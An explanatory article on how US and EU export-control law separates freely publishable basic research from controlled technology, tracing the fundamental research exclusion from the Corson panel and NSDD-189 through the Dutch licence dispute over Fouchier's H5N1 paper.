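# How dual-use regimes have drawn the legal line between basic research and products

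## How the law reaches scientific knowledge

Some scientific knowledge has both civilian and military uses, and governments have tried for decades to keep the dangerous part from rivals without stopping research. Much of that effort relies on export law, which covers software, drawings, e-mails and conversations as well as goods crossing borders. The law has to separate science, which anyone may share, from products, which may need a licence.

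The legal line can separate different forms of the same work. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method and wrote it up as a paper and as computer source code. The State Department first told him he needed an export licence for both. In June 1995, after he had sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper but kept it for the code, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), an opinion the court later withdrew. American law still makes a similar distinction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a printed book of encryption source code is outside the regulations, even though a reader could type the code onto a disk. The same code on a disk is covered unless it is publicly available and meets some further conditions.

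### The terms

Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses. The American definition, in the *Definitions of Terms* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), adds uses in weapons proliferation. BIS is part of the US Commerce Department and runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American rules for dual-use items. The EAR also cover purely commercial goods, so an item can be "subject to the EAR" and still need no licence. Whether it needs one depends on its entry in the Commerce Control List, its destination, its recipient and its intended use.

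In export law, "technology" means the information a person needs to develop, make, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It can include a formula, a blueprint, a spoken explanation, or what a visitor learns by looking at equipment. Information that isn't needed for any of these purposes falls outside the definition, which is why much of astronomy is not subject to the regulations. The American arms rules use the term "technical data" for much the same thing.

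Knowledge can be exported without any physical object leaving the country. Lawyers call it an intangible transfer when software or technology crosses the border by e-mail, telephone or download. Regulation (EU) 2021/821, the European Union's dual-use law, expressly covers such transfers. In the text published by EU Monitor, an exporter includes anyone who decides to transmit software or technology electronically to a destination outside the Union's customs territory, or to make it available in electronic form to people there. The Union's official summary, EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, lists researchers among possible exporters.

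These definitions are hard to apply to cloud storage, because a scientist may not know which country a file is stored in. In the preamble to its regulation, the European Union (2021) proposed general licences or common interpretations for cloud transmissions. American rules instead set specific conditions. Storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a set standard and does not intentionally store it in one of a listed group of countries.

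American law also treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. This "deemed export" is to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in Texas who shows a visiting foreign colleague the drawings for a controlled machine has legally exported them to the colleague's home country. Permanent residents of the United States and certain people protected under immigration law do not count as foreign persons. For a university laboratory with graduate students from many countries, the deemed export rule is the part of export law that matters most from day to day.

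### Four instruments

Classification is the oldest and bluntest way to control knowledge. An official marks information as secret, and only people with clearance may see it. The government can ordinarily classify only information it owns, produces or controls, so classification suits weapons laboratories better than campuses. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985) nonetheless made it the preferred way to control federally funded university science. Under the directive, the government should classify research results where national security requires control and otherwise leave them unrestricted. The directive's wording, reproduced in Hardy (2004), in *Export Controls and Universities*, makes an exception for restrictions provided by US statutes, which are also the basis for export controls.

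Export licensing reaches much further, because it applies to private knowledge and to research with no government money in it. Two agencies handle most of the licensing. BIS runs the EAR for dual-use items, and the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) for military ones. The Energy Department separately controls technology for producing special nuclear material. The Commerce Control List covers knowledge as well as hardware, with separate groups for equipment and related technology in each of its ten categories, from nuclear materials to propulsion. The ITAR list is shorter and vaguer. Hardy pointed out that, as of 2004, it included scientific and research satellites, which left university space scientists working under rules for weapons.

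Both sets of regulations contain exclusions for science. The two most important are the fundamental research exclusion, for research that scientists intend to publish, and the exclusion for information already available to the public.

Funding gives governments a third means of control over research. An agency can attach conditions to a grant, which researchers are free to decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes the current American conditions. Researchers must disclose their foreign ties, stay out of certain foreign talent-recruitment programmes and take security training, and some universities must run security programmes. Other conditions restrict access to the research itself. A contract may let the sponsoring agency review a manuscript and refuse permission to publish it, or may bar foreign citizens from the project. Under the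 EAR, even one such term keeps the results of government-funded research from qualifying as fundamental research, which is exempt from export control, until the researchers have satisfied the term and are free to publish.

The least familiar instrument is the patent secrecy order. A patent application gives the government a full technical description of an invention before the public sees it. If a defence agency judges that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent and Trademark Office can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the inventor worked alone and took no public money. The order also matters to export law, because information in a published patent is not subject to the EAR unless a secrecy order covers it.

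### From Vienna to the EU's list

National lists of controlled items would do little if a buyer could get the same item from another country, so exporting countries negotiate their lists together. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies negotiated theirs in the Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM, a 17-member body that restricted strategic exports to communist countries. COCOM disbanded in March 1994. Its members agreed on a successor in December 1995, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank.

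The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 participating states, including Russia, and meets in Vienna. Its members exchange information about what they sell and keep two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods and technologies, which they revise each year. In 2025, for example, they rewrote entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, and dropped some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance, according to the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025).

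Members of the Arrangement, which issues no licences itself, put the agreed lists into their own law. The European Union does this through Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which lists the items that need authorisation to leave the Union. The European Commission amends the annex about once a year. On 14 September 2026 it announced an update incorporating decisions taken in 2025 by Wassenaar, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological items) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) that the Council and the European Parliament then had two months to scrutinise the update. It appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November as Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, according to *Check your material master* (2026) by the trade-software firm AEB. The decisions from the December 2025 meeting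 in Vienna therefore took nearly a year to become binding European law.

The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, which has become a problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the EU and a growing number of states responded by adopting controls without waiting for agreement. The September update reflects this, since it includes extra commitments that EU members had accepted within the Arrangement.

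### Basic, applied, development

The categories governments use to budget for research seem to offer a ready-made line between science and products, but they are based on the purpose of the spending, not on whether the results could hurt anyone. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view, applied research seeks new knowledge for a practical purpose, and development uses existing knowledge to make or improve a product or process.

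An experiment on how a pathogen spreads can count as basic research in a budget and still alarm public-health officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that American policy controls some biological research, including fundamental research, because of the risks it poses. Cryptography is also hard to classify, since it is a branch of applied mathematics, yet the State Department classed Bernstein's method as a munition. Most development work, meanwhile, goes into products of no military interest.

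The legal line fits commerce a little better, though still loosely. Development projects tend to be closer to the market, and export controls are more likely to apply to them. But academic research has also become more closely connected to commercial applications since 1985, according to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. JASON added that civilian innovation now matters more to military performance than it did then.

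The legal texts divide the three categories at different points. Directive 189, as quoted in Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021) for the university's staff, treats both basic and applied research as free, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. The Wassenaar and EU lists exempt only "basic scientific research", defined as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and not primarily directed at a practical aim. An applied university project intended for publication can therefore be exempt in Boston but fall outside the research exemption in Berlin, where sending the technology to a colleague abroad requires a licence if it is listed.

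In export law, "development" covers every stage before serial production, including design research, design concepts and the building and testing of prototypes. A doctoral student who builds a working prototype may therefore be producing "development" information for licensing purposes, even if the grant classifies the work as basic research.

### Six views of the line, and where they part

The budget categories do not set a boundary, so lawmakers, courts and scientists have had to argue about where to draw one. Six views have emerged, and each is partly reflected in existing law or has shaped it through the courts.

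- Research should be free if the people doing it mean to publish it, which is the principle of the American fundamental research exclusion.
- Research should be free until it takes on a practical aim, as under the Wassenaar and EU exemption for basic scientific research.
- Control should depend on how much harm the knowledge could do, whatever its purpose, as in American policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science work that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm.
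- Ideas should circulate freely while working tools need a licence, the thinking behind rules that free a printed page of encryption code and control the electronic file.
- Nobody should need a government licence to publish anything, because such a licence is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens, which is what Bernstein argued in court.
- Control should depend on who receives the knowledge, as it does in the deemed-export rule and in research-security conditions on grants.

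These views are not all rivals, and American law uses several of them at once. They part most clearly over three questions.

People disagree about whether the boundary has moved. On paper it has barely shifted since 1985. The Congressional Research Service judges that Directive 189's framework has largely persisted, and JASON concluded in 2024 that its principles remain valid. But over the same decades officials have added conditions on partners, affiliations and foreign funding, so a scientist filling in the forms might reasonably feel that less research is exempt than before.

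Anyone who wants to restrict publication also has to show that past controls kept something from an adversary for a useful length of time. But restrictions meant to protect national security can weaken it by slowing discovery, and this harm is hard to measure.

The newest question is how these tests apply to AI models. A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture, make it work. A company can post them online as easily as a paper, and anyone who downloads them has a working system. A test based on publication would seem to exempt posted weights, and a test based on practical aims would cover nearly every commercial model. A test based on the recipient makes little sense when anyone may download the file. In January 2025, Commerce tried to list some model weights in the technology section of its control list. It never enforced that rule and formally rescinded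 it in November 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which tightens control over the chips and data centres that train and run the models.

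## The case for freeing all research meant for publication

The first of the six views is the most firmly established in American law. On this view, research should need no export licence if the researchers intend to publish their results and nobody has the power to stop them, however practical or sensitive the subject. The rule grew out of disputes in the early 1980s over who could attend scientific conferences and what speakers could say there.

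### Conferences as exports

In 1980 the American Vacuum Society, a professional body for physicists and engineers, organised an international symposium on magnetic bubble memories, a form of computer storage. Five days before it opened, the Commerce Department told the organisers that exchanging technical information with foreign nationals in the United States was an export. This implied, according to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting* (1984), that every talk needed a licence, and that organisers and speakers without one risked heavy fines and up to ten years in prison. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from Hungary, Poland, China and the Soviet Union. Other foreign participants had to sign agreements not to "re-export" what they learned. A year later, Physics Today reported, the society was trying to persuade the government to exempt any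 talk at a meeting open to the public.

A larger confrontation came in August 1982, at the annual symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers in San Diego. Physics Today reported that the Commerce Department sent the society's officers a telegram the night before the symposium began, warning that some presentations might break export rules. Officials then warned speakers in person at the meeting, because the Defense Department was worried about the Russian and East European visitors there. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 scheduled papers, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). A later National Academies list puts the number withdrawn at 100 of 700.

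The papers were unclassified and covered subjects such as laser communications and infrared optics. Most came from government employees or from projects the Defense Department funded, so the department's funding officers could have looked at them well before the meeting. By the following February, many of the withdrawn papers seemed likely to appear in the published proceedings.

### The Corson panel

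A panel of the National Academy of Sciences had just finished studying the same problem, with money from the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. Its chairman was Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University. The members came from government and industry as well as universities, and included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former under secretary of defense and four executives of high-technology companies. All of them obtained security clearances, six received intelligence briefings at the highest level, and the panel's conclusions were unanimous.

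The panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology and that a significant part of the loss had damaged national security. But it concluded that universities and open scientific communication were the source of "very little" of the problem. The National Academies reported that the panel had examined the cases in which the country lost critical technology, and nobody could show it a documented example that resulted directly from open scientific communication. The losses came through legal purchases of equipment, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third countries. Corson's *What price security?* (1983) reprints a Central Intelligence Agency table with the same emphasis, listing mostly hardware and industrial processes, such as whole computer systems, semiconductor production equipment and furnaces for making the large titanium plates used in submarines.

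The Defense Department was more concerned. Its 1985 report on Soviet acquisitions cited a Soviet estimate that information from about 35 conferences had saved military researchers about 100 man-years of work, according to *Controls on Sensitive Research* (1986), an article in the MRS Bulletin, a materials science journal. The estimate is evidence that the Soviets collected information deliberately and benefited from it, but the benefit was small, equal to about a year's work for a hundred people from conferences held over several years.

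The panel attributed the low leakage to the difference between published science and know-how. A journal article seldom lets a reader build anything. The valuable part is the "recipe", the practical steps that turn a principle into a product, which people learn by working beside those who already know them. The panel therefore worried more about a visitor who joined a microelectronics project for a year than about one who listened to a lecture. It also warned that its finding might not last, because universities were moving closer to engineering and product development.

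The panel argued for what it called security by accomplishment. American industry could turn new science into products faster than its rivals, so the country would stay ahead even if everyone read the same papers. Secrecy would slow the United States as well as its rivals. The panel cited the transistor as an example, saying that the free circulation of information about it in the early 1950s had greatly boosted the American electronics industry.

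Still, the panel did not want everything free. It would have allowed restrictions on university research only where four conditions held at once:

- the technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and application;
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
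- the United States was the only source, or the other sources guarded it equally well.

Research on monoclonal antibodies did not meet all four conditions because the panel could see no significant military advance coming from it. Aerodynamics did not because the field was mature and slow-moving. Part of microelectronics might. If work met all four conditions but still did not merit classification, the panel called it a "gray area" and proposed mild contract terms. The funding agency would have 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a manuscript, and could bar citizens of named countries from working on the project. The panel advised against using export regulations for government-funded university research in the gray area.

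Corson later summed up the general approach as "high walls around narrow areas". The government was then doing nearly the opposite. Its Militarily Critical Technologies List, meant to guide export controls, ran to 700 pages and included high-vacuum technology and magnets that factories made every day. The version Corson described was also secret, so people could be fined heavily under rules whose basis they were not allowed to read.

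### Directive 189

President Reagan adopted part of this advice on 21 September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share "broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development because companies or governments ordinarily restrict the results.

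The directive's means of control is classification. An agency should consider whether to classify research before it awards a grant, and review the work periodically afterwards. Agencies may not restrict federally funded unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes".

The directive was simpler than the Corson scheme and, on its face, more generous. It has neither the grey area nor the four conditions, so an agency must either classify the research or leave it alone. Five months earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* (1985), the Pentagon had restricted about 30 papers at an optics meeting in Washington under review terms that the scientists had accepted with their Defense Department grants. The new policy seemed to rule out such restrictions.

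The closing clause about statutes immediately worried close readers, because export controls rest on statutes and agencies could still apply them to unclassified research. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, welcomed the directive in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) but called the clause a subtle "out" that needed watching. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* (1986), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, described the clause as a loophole. The memorandum that accompanied the directive to cabinet officers stressed that agencies kept their statutory powers over unclassified information, and did not mention the need for openness. The Corson panel had wanted export law kept away from government-funded campus research, but the directive left that question to whoever wrote the export regulations.

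Commerce proposed its version in May 1986, with nearly the same definition of fundamental research and a statement that university research would normally qualify. But a university would lose the freedom to share its findings if it accepted specific national security controls in a government contract. The Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of research universities, objected that this contradicted the directive, under which only classification should restrict such work. A lawyer for Hewlett-Packard complained that the draft also withheld the exemption from industrial research subject to "national security considerations" without explaining what those were. Researchers who accept national security restrictions still lose the exemption today.

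### The test, step by step

Under section 734.8 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security currently excludes technology and software from its regulations if they arise during, or result from, fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them.

The phrase "arise during, or result from" extends the exclusion to what the project itself produces, both the final results and the unfinished designs, measurements and code that a team shares before it has written anything. This allows foreign students to take part in a laboratory's daily work. The exclusion does not cover controlled information that somebody brings in from outside.

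"Fundamental research" means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The test is how the researchers will treat the results. The definition does not mention universities or federal money, and it no longer contains the words "basic and applied".

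The EAR ties intent to publish largely to contract terms. It treats researchers as intending to publish to the extent that they are free to do so without restriction. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that work intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it. But if a researcher, university or company decides to keep a result confidential, that result is subject to the EAR from then on.

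Some reviews before publication leave research within the exclusion. A sponsor may check a manuscript to protect patent rights if the check delays publication only temporarily. It may also check that the authors have not accidentally disclosed confidential information it gave them. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their employer's own clearance system. If a sponsor can refuse permission to publish for any other reason, the results fall outside the exclusion.

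For government-funded work, the disqualifying terms include publication vetoes and limits on foreign participation. A contract clause that only states that export laws exist, or that the government can classify information, does not disqualify the research. Any term that does, whether from a public or a private sponsor, disqualifies the research only while it is in force.

Under section 734.7, unclassified technology and software count as "published", and so fall outside the EAR, once anyone can obtain them without restrictions on sharing them further. Making them available in a library, by open subscription, on a public website or at a conference open to interested members of the public is enough. The exclusion does not cover certain encryption software or computer files ready for use in making guns.

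The same section lets an author send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal editors, reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, as long as the author intends to make it public if they accept it. Speakers at a meeting like the 1980 bubble-memory symposium could now rely on this section.

### What stays controlled

The exclusion covers the knowledge that research produces, but the ordinary rules still apply to what goes into it. According to University of Hawaii guidance, controlled data that a sponsor gives a university may remain off limits to foreign students even when the project's results are unrestricted. Equipment, materials and components may also need a licence to leave the country. The technical specifications and repair manuals that come with an instrument can need one before a foreign colleague in the same building may read them.

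Complying with equipment controls is a considerable burden for universities. A major research university may own 100,000 or more instruments and buy thousands of new ones each year, according to the National Academies' *Optimizing the Nation's Investment in Academic Research* (2016). Staff have to work out which are on a control list. For each one that is, the university may have to keep some foreign researchers away from it, apply for a licence or use an inferior instrument instead. Returning a controlled instrument to the foreign laboratory that made it can also require a licence.

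Company laboratories can use the EAR exclusion on the same terms as universities. If a firm lets its chemists publish a study and expects them to, the regulations do not cover the unpublished results. They apply again if the firm decides to treat the results as a trade secret. In 1986, by contrast, the Defense Department proposed to count both basic and exploratory development work as fundamental when a university did it, but only basic work when a company did. Corson had argued that export rules should treat university and industrial laboratories exactly alike, as the EAR now does for this exclusion.

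A line based on openness would free some research budgeted as applied and control some budgeted as basic. Engineers trying to make a cheaper radar component are doing applied research, but their results would not be controlled if they were free to publish them. Physicists studying how electrons move through the component's material are doing basic research, but if their sponsor can veto their papers, any finding that a manufacturer would need to develop a listed component would be controlled technology. Much pure science would still need no licence, because it does not meet the legal definition of technology or because the control list does not cover it.

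### The narrower rule for arms

The State Department's rules for military items, the ITAR, contain a narrower counterpart. They list fundamental research as one of eight ways information can enter the "public domain" and so escape control. The wording in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), which the department has since moved to section 120.34, limits it to science and engineering research at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so company laboratories and universities abroad cannot rely on it.

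Under the definition Oklahoma State University quotes, university research is disqualified if the university or its researchers accept other restrictions on publishing the results, or if federal money comes with specific controls on access to them. The definition has no list of permitted reviews like the one in the EAR, so even an ordinary patent delay requires some interpretation.

The ITAR is also stricter than the EAR about how information becomes public. Presenting information at an open conference makes it public only if the conference is in the United States, and releasing it in some other form requires approval from the responsible government department, according to the text that CustomsMobile, a website that republishes customs rules, carried in February 2026. Under the EAR, an author can post most unclassified technology online without such approval. Because the ITAR treats fundamental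 research as a route into the public domain, the status of unpublished results is in doubt. *Resources for SRAs*, a University of South Florida guide for research administrators, warns that they may not qualify until the relevant agency has approved them for unlimited release.

### One sensor, four contracts

Suppose a university group is improving an infrared sensor that appears on the Commerce Control List. Sending the sensor's technology to China would require a licence, and one of the group's doctoral students is a Chinese citizen. The sponsor lends the group a prototype and gives it confidential, controlled instructions for making the sensor. Whatever the contract says about publication, the group needs a licence before it ships the prototype to China or shows the student the instructions. But the contract's publication terms do determine whether the group needs a licence to share its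 own discoveries.

With no restrictions, the group can publish whatever it likes. If its members intend to publish their measurements, new designs and simulation code, these are outside the EAR as soon as they arise. The student can work with all of them, and the professor can e-mail a draft paper to a co-author in Shanghai.

Under a 60-day patent review, the sponsor may read each manuscript and file a patent application before publication. The results have the same status as under an unrestricted contract, because the delay is temporary and serves only to protect patent rights. If the university and sponsor agreed to keep one design as a trade secret, only that design would become subject to the EAR, and the student would need a licence to see it.

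Because the sponsor can refuse permission to publish, the researchers are not free to decide, even if they intend to publish and the sponsor never refuses. Their results are therefore subject to the EAR from the first day, and the student needs a licence for any that amount to controlled sensor technology. When the sponsor clears a paper without conditions, its contents are no longer subject to the EAR, but the unpublished data in the laboratory's files remain controlled. The university could have avoided this by limiting the sponsor's review to a check for the sponsor's own recipe.

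Some sponsors leave publication alone but bar non-citizens from the project. When a federal agency does this, the EAR treats the bar as a specific national security control, and the results do not qualify as fundamental research until the group has satisfied the control and can publish freely. The regulation is less explicit about private sponsors, but research offices treat the fundamental research exclusion as lost there too. Berkeley Lab, a federal laboratory in California, tells its staff that the exclusion does not apply once they accept citizenship limits on a team. Oregon State University's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* warns that agreeing to keep foreign nationals off a project can expose both the investigator and the university to penalties.

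The Corson panel proposed a term like the one in the last contract, barring certain foreign citizens from a project, as a mild alternative to export control. Under the present rules, a professor who accepts that term makes the research subject to export control, and may then need a licence to discuss the results with a foreign colleague who was never on the team. The panel's other proposal, a 60-day government review with no veto, would probably leave the research exempt, since the EAR's example of a disqualifying review is one that lets the government withhold permission to publish.

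The answers would change if the sensor were a military item under the ITAR. An American university with the unrestricted contract would still have the research exclusion, though there would be some doubt about whether it covered results not yet published. A company doing the same work would have no research exclusion.

### Why universities defend this line

The rule is practical for universities because they can apply it when they sign a contract. The research office reads the publication and participation clauses and knows whether the rule covers the project. Nobody has to predict what the work might discover or decide whether it is basic enough. Deciding what counted as basic caused trouble in the 1980s. *Controls on Sensitive Research* reports that a security official at the Energy Department said then that at least ten definitions of fundamental research were probably in use there.

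The rule also suits universities because graduate students learn by doing research, so any limit on a project limits their education too. The Corson panel doubted that a campus could monitor lectures, seminars and conversations with visitors. The 2016 National Academies committee said that some researchers and administrators had given up on projects in areas such as space research rather than deal with licensing. It admitted that such losses are hard to document, which weakens the claim. It mainly complained about deemed exports and controlled equipment, which the exclusion does not cover.

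The same institutions oppose exceptions for sensitive fields. The Association of American Universities (AAU) has endorsed advice from the JASON scientists' study of foreign influence to reaffirm the principles of NSDD-189 and not to close off particular areas of fundamental research. COGR's 1986 protest rested on the same idea, that if the government thinks a project is dangerous enough to restrict, it should classify it openly and let the university decide whether to take the work.

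### The danger that the test leaves out

The obvious weakness of section 734.8 is that none of its steps depends on how much damage the knowledge could do. Even a harmless result becomes subject to the EAR if a sponsor can veto the paper, and an alarming one stays outside the EAR if its author intends to publish it. With few exceptions, an author can also remove unclassified dual-use technology from control by posting it online. The Corson panel's four conditions included military benefit, but the directive and the later regulations dropped them.

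The panel had considered a form of this objection because it also wanted a broad exemption for unclassified information available inside the United States. According to the National Academies, the panel called the danger hypothetical and gave three reasons for accepting the risk. Companies rarely give valuable research to competitors. Most research with near-term military uses is done under government contract, so the government can classify it or negotiate limits in advance. Scientists who understand a genuine security concern will respond to it.

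These answers work well for the technologies the panel had in mind. Microelectronics was expensive, and its most useful secrets lay in production methods that firms already guarded. The answers work less well for biology. A university study of a dangerous pathogen may have no commercial value to protect and no defence contract behind it, and its authors may disagree with officials about the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* observed that the publications then causing alarm fell outside the areas traditionally covered by classification and export control.

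Mitchel Wallerstein, who had been on the Corson panel's staff and later ran technology security policy at the Defense Department, took up this problem after the September 11 attacks. In *Remarks for the NAS/CSIS Meeting on "Scientific Openness and National Security"*, Wallerstein (2003) still thought the panel had been right about open campuses. He argued that the Soviet Union had needed large amounts of advanced engineering knowledge to catch up with Western weapons, whereas a terrorist group might need only a few technical details and a handful of trained people. He pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that carried out the Tokyo subway attack. The cult had recruited chemical engineers and life scientists and paid for its own weapons research.

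Wallerstein also faulted universities for seeking large sums of public money while resisting codes of conduct. For the few areas of the life sciences that bear directly on biological weapons, he proposed that authors keep laboratory "recipes" out of print and accept a modest delay for security review. A body of life scientists could run a voluntary review of work done without federal money.

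## The case for ending the exemption where a practical aim begins

In the United States, researchers who produce a worrying pathogen study can usually avoid export control if they are free to publish their results and intend to. European Union law exempts research only until it takes on a practical aim, after which an intention to publish makes no difference. In 2012 the Dutch government applied this rule to a paper on bird flu. *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) reports that this was the first time a scientist in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal.

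### The European definition

Annex I of the EU's dual-use regulation exempts technology that comes from "basic scientific research", a term that originated in the international export control regimes. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), a non-binding guide for universities and laboratories, reproduces the definition. It covers experiments and theoretical studies that scientists carry out "principally" to learn something new about observable facts or the basic principles behind phenomena, and that are "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The words "principally" and "primarily" allow a project some practical side, as long as that is not its main purpose.

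Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, traces this language to the Frascati Manual, a handbook that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wrote for surveys of research spending. The manual defines applied research as work directed primarily towards a specific practical aim. The export definition uses the same phrase with "not" in front of it, so whether someone needs a licence now depends on a category designed for statisticians.

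A separate exemption covers technology "in the public domain", meaning technology already released without limits on how others may pass it on. A journal article still qualifies if readers must pay or register, as long as anyone may do so. A third exemption covers the minimum information needed for a patent application, except in nuclear technology.

Most papers never need an exemption, because export controls cover only information specific enough to help someone develop, produce or use a listed item. For most of the list, the information must also be responsible for the item's listed performance. The Commission's guide gives the example of chips that convert analogue signals to digital ones, which are listed if they have a resolution of at least 16 bits and take more than 65 million samples a second. A document that explains how to reach that speed, but not that resolution, is not controlled.

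The European and American tests can lead to opposite results for the same project. The university group with the infrared sensor and an unrestricted contract needs no American licence to share its results. In Germany the group's aim would count as practical, so it would need a licence to e-mail the new design to Shanghai. Conversely, American physicists lose their exclusion if a sponsor can veto their papers, but such a veto would not in itself make a German team's work any less basic.

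### Why purpose might be the better test

The Corson panel distinguished published science from the practical recipe for a product, and the European test follows that distinction more closely than the American one. Under the European test, a recipe for a listed item stays controlled even if its author wants to publish it, whereas American law lets the author end the control by publishing.

The test also limits paperwork. As Charatsis notes, the exemption protects scientists from undue interference and officials from a large number of pointless applications. Work with a practical aim can still go ahead if a licensing office reviews and approves it first.

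### Two papers on bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. Scientists use ferrets to study flu because ferret airways resemble human ones. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, had obtained a similar result. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both projects. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

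The American government referred the papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that could only make recommendations. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to print the general findings but leave out the details others would need to repeat the experiments. The members thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

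A World Health Organization (WHO) expert meeting in February 2012, which both scientists attended, came to the opposite conclusion. H5N1 might still cause a pandemic, and the participants thought the findings could help health agencies watch for dangerous strains, so they recommended full publication. They considered redaction unworkable because no system existed for deciding which researchers could see the missing details.

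At the end of March the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's, and asked for some clarifications. The minority thought that even the revised version could enable misuse in the near term. According to *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, board member Michael Imperiale said that a major factor in the reversal was that there was no practical way to share the studies selectively. He added that export controls might have restricted selective sharing anyway.

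### A licence to submit a manuscript

The Dutch government then explained its position in a letter to parliament on 19 April, *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012). EU law required a licence to export the virus itself, and ministers said the same applied to detailed information about developing or producing it. Fouchier's manuscript contained such information, so he needed a licence before he could offer it to an American journal. An earlier version had already reached *Science* and the American reviewers in 2011.

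Export law was the tool available to the ministers, though not an obvious fit. Many officials had wanted to block the paper outright but had no legal power to do so, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*. That September the Dutch government told parliament that it had no policy or detailed requirements for dual-use research at any stage, from grant application to publication.

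In April Fouchier vowed in *Nature* that he would not seek an export licence for any journal paper (Grant, *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*). The maximum penalty for exporting without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. On 23 April officials met scientists and security experts in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. Fouchier applied the next day under protest, maintaining that his work was exempt basic science (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2012). Henk Bleker, the minister responsible for foreign trade, granted the licence without conditions on 27 April. His ministry said he had considered freedom of research, health, safety and the American board's new advice. *Science* published the paper in June.

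The episode raised awkward questions about treating publication as an export. A normal licence names a recipient, but a journal article can reach anyone. Charatsis points out that the law is unclear on whether the author, the editor or both are exporting when a manuscript goes out for review. The Dutch authorities treated the author as the exporter, since the author can withdraw an article at any time before it appears.

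### Why Kawaoka needed no licence

Kawaoka also sent his manuscript abroad, to the British journal *Nature*, which published it in May 2012. He did not have to apply for an American export licence. Charatsis concludes that the H5N1 papers qualified as fundamental research under the US regulations, because the researchers meant to publish them and had accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. US officials did not have to decide whether making a virus airborne was a practical aim. The government dealt with the danger by asking for expert advice instead.

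This explains Imperiale's remark about selective sharing. If Kawaoka had followed the board's first recommendation, he would no longer have intended to publish the missing details, so they would probably have lost the exclusion. He might then have needed licences to send them to flu researchers abroad. American law made it simpler to publish the methods worldwide than to share them with a few trusted laboratories.

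The Export Law Blog objected to the American approach at the time, questioning whether publication alone can turn sensitive material into fundamental research. The Dutch government said it cannot.

### The Haarlem ruling

Erasmus challenged the licence requirement, first through an official objection, which the government rejected in December 2012, and then in the district court at Haarlem. Both sides agreed that the EU list covered H5N1 and the technology for producing it, but they disagreed about the exemptions.

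Fouchier argued that the work was basic because its purpose was to learn about the genetic principles that govern airborne transmission. He also argued that it was in the public domain, since his team had used published techniques and existing knowledge of past pandemics. The government replied that the overall objective might well be fundamental, but that the experiments in each phase had practical objectives. It also replied that known methods could still lead to new results, and that the journals' willingness to publish the papers suggested that these results were new.

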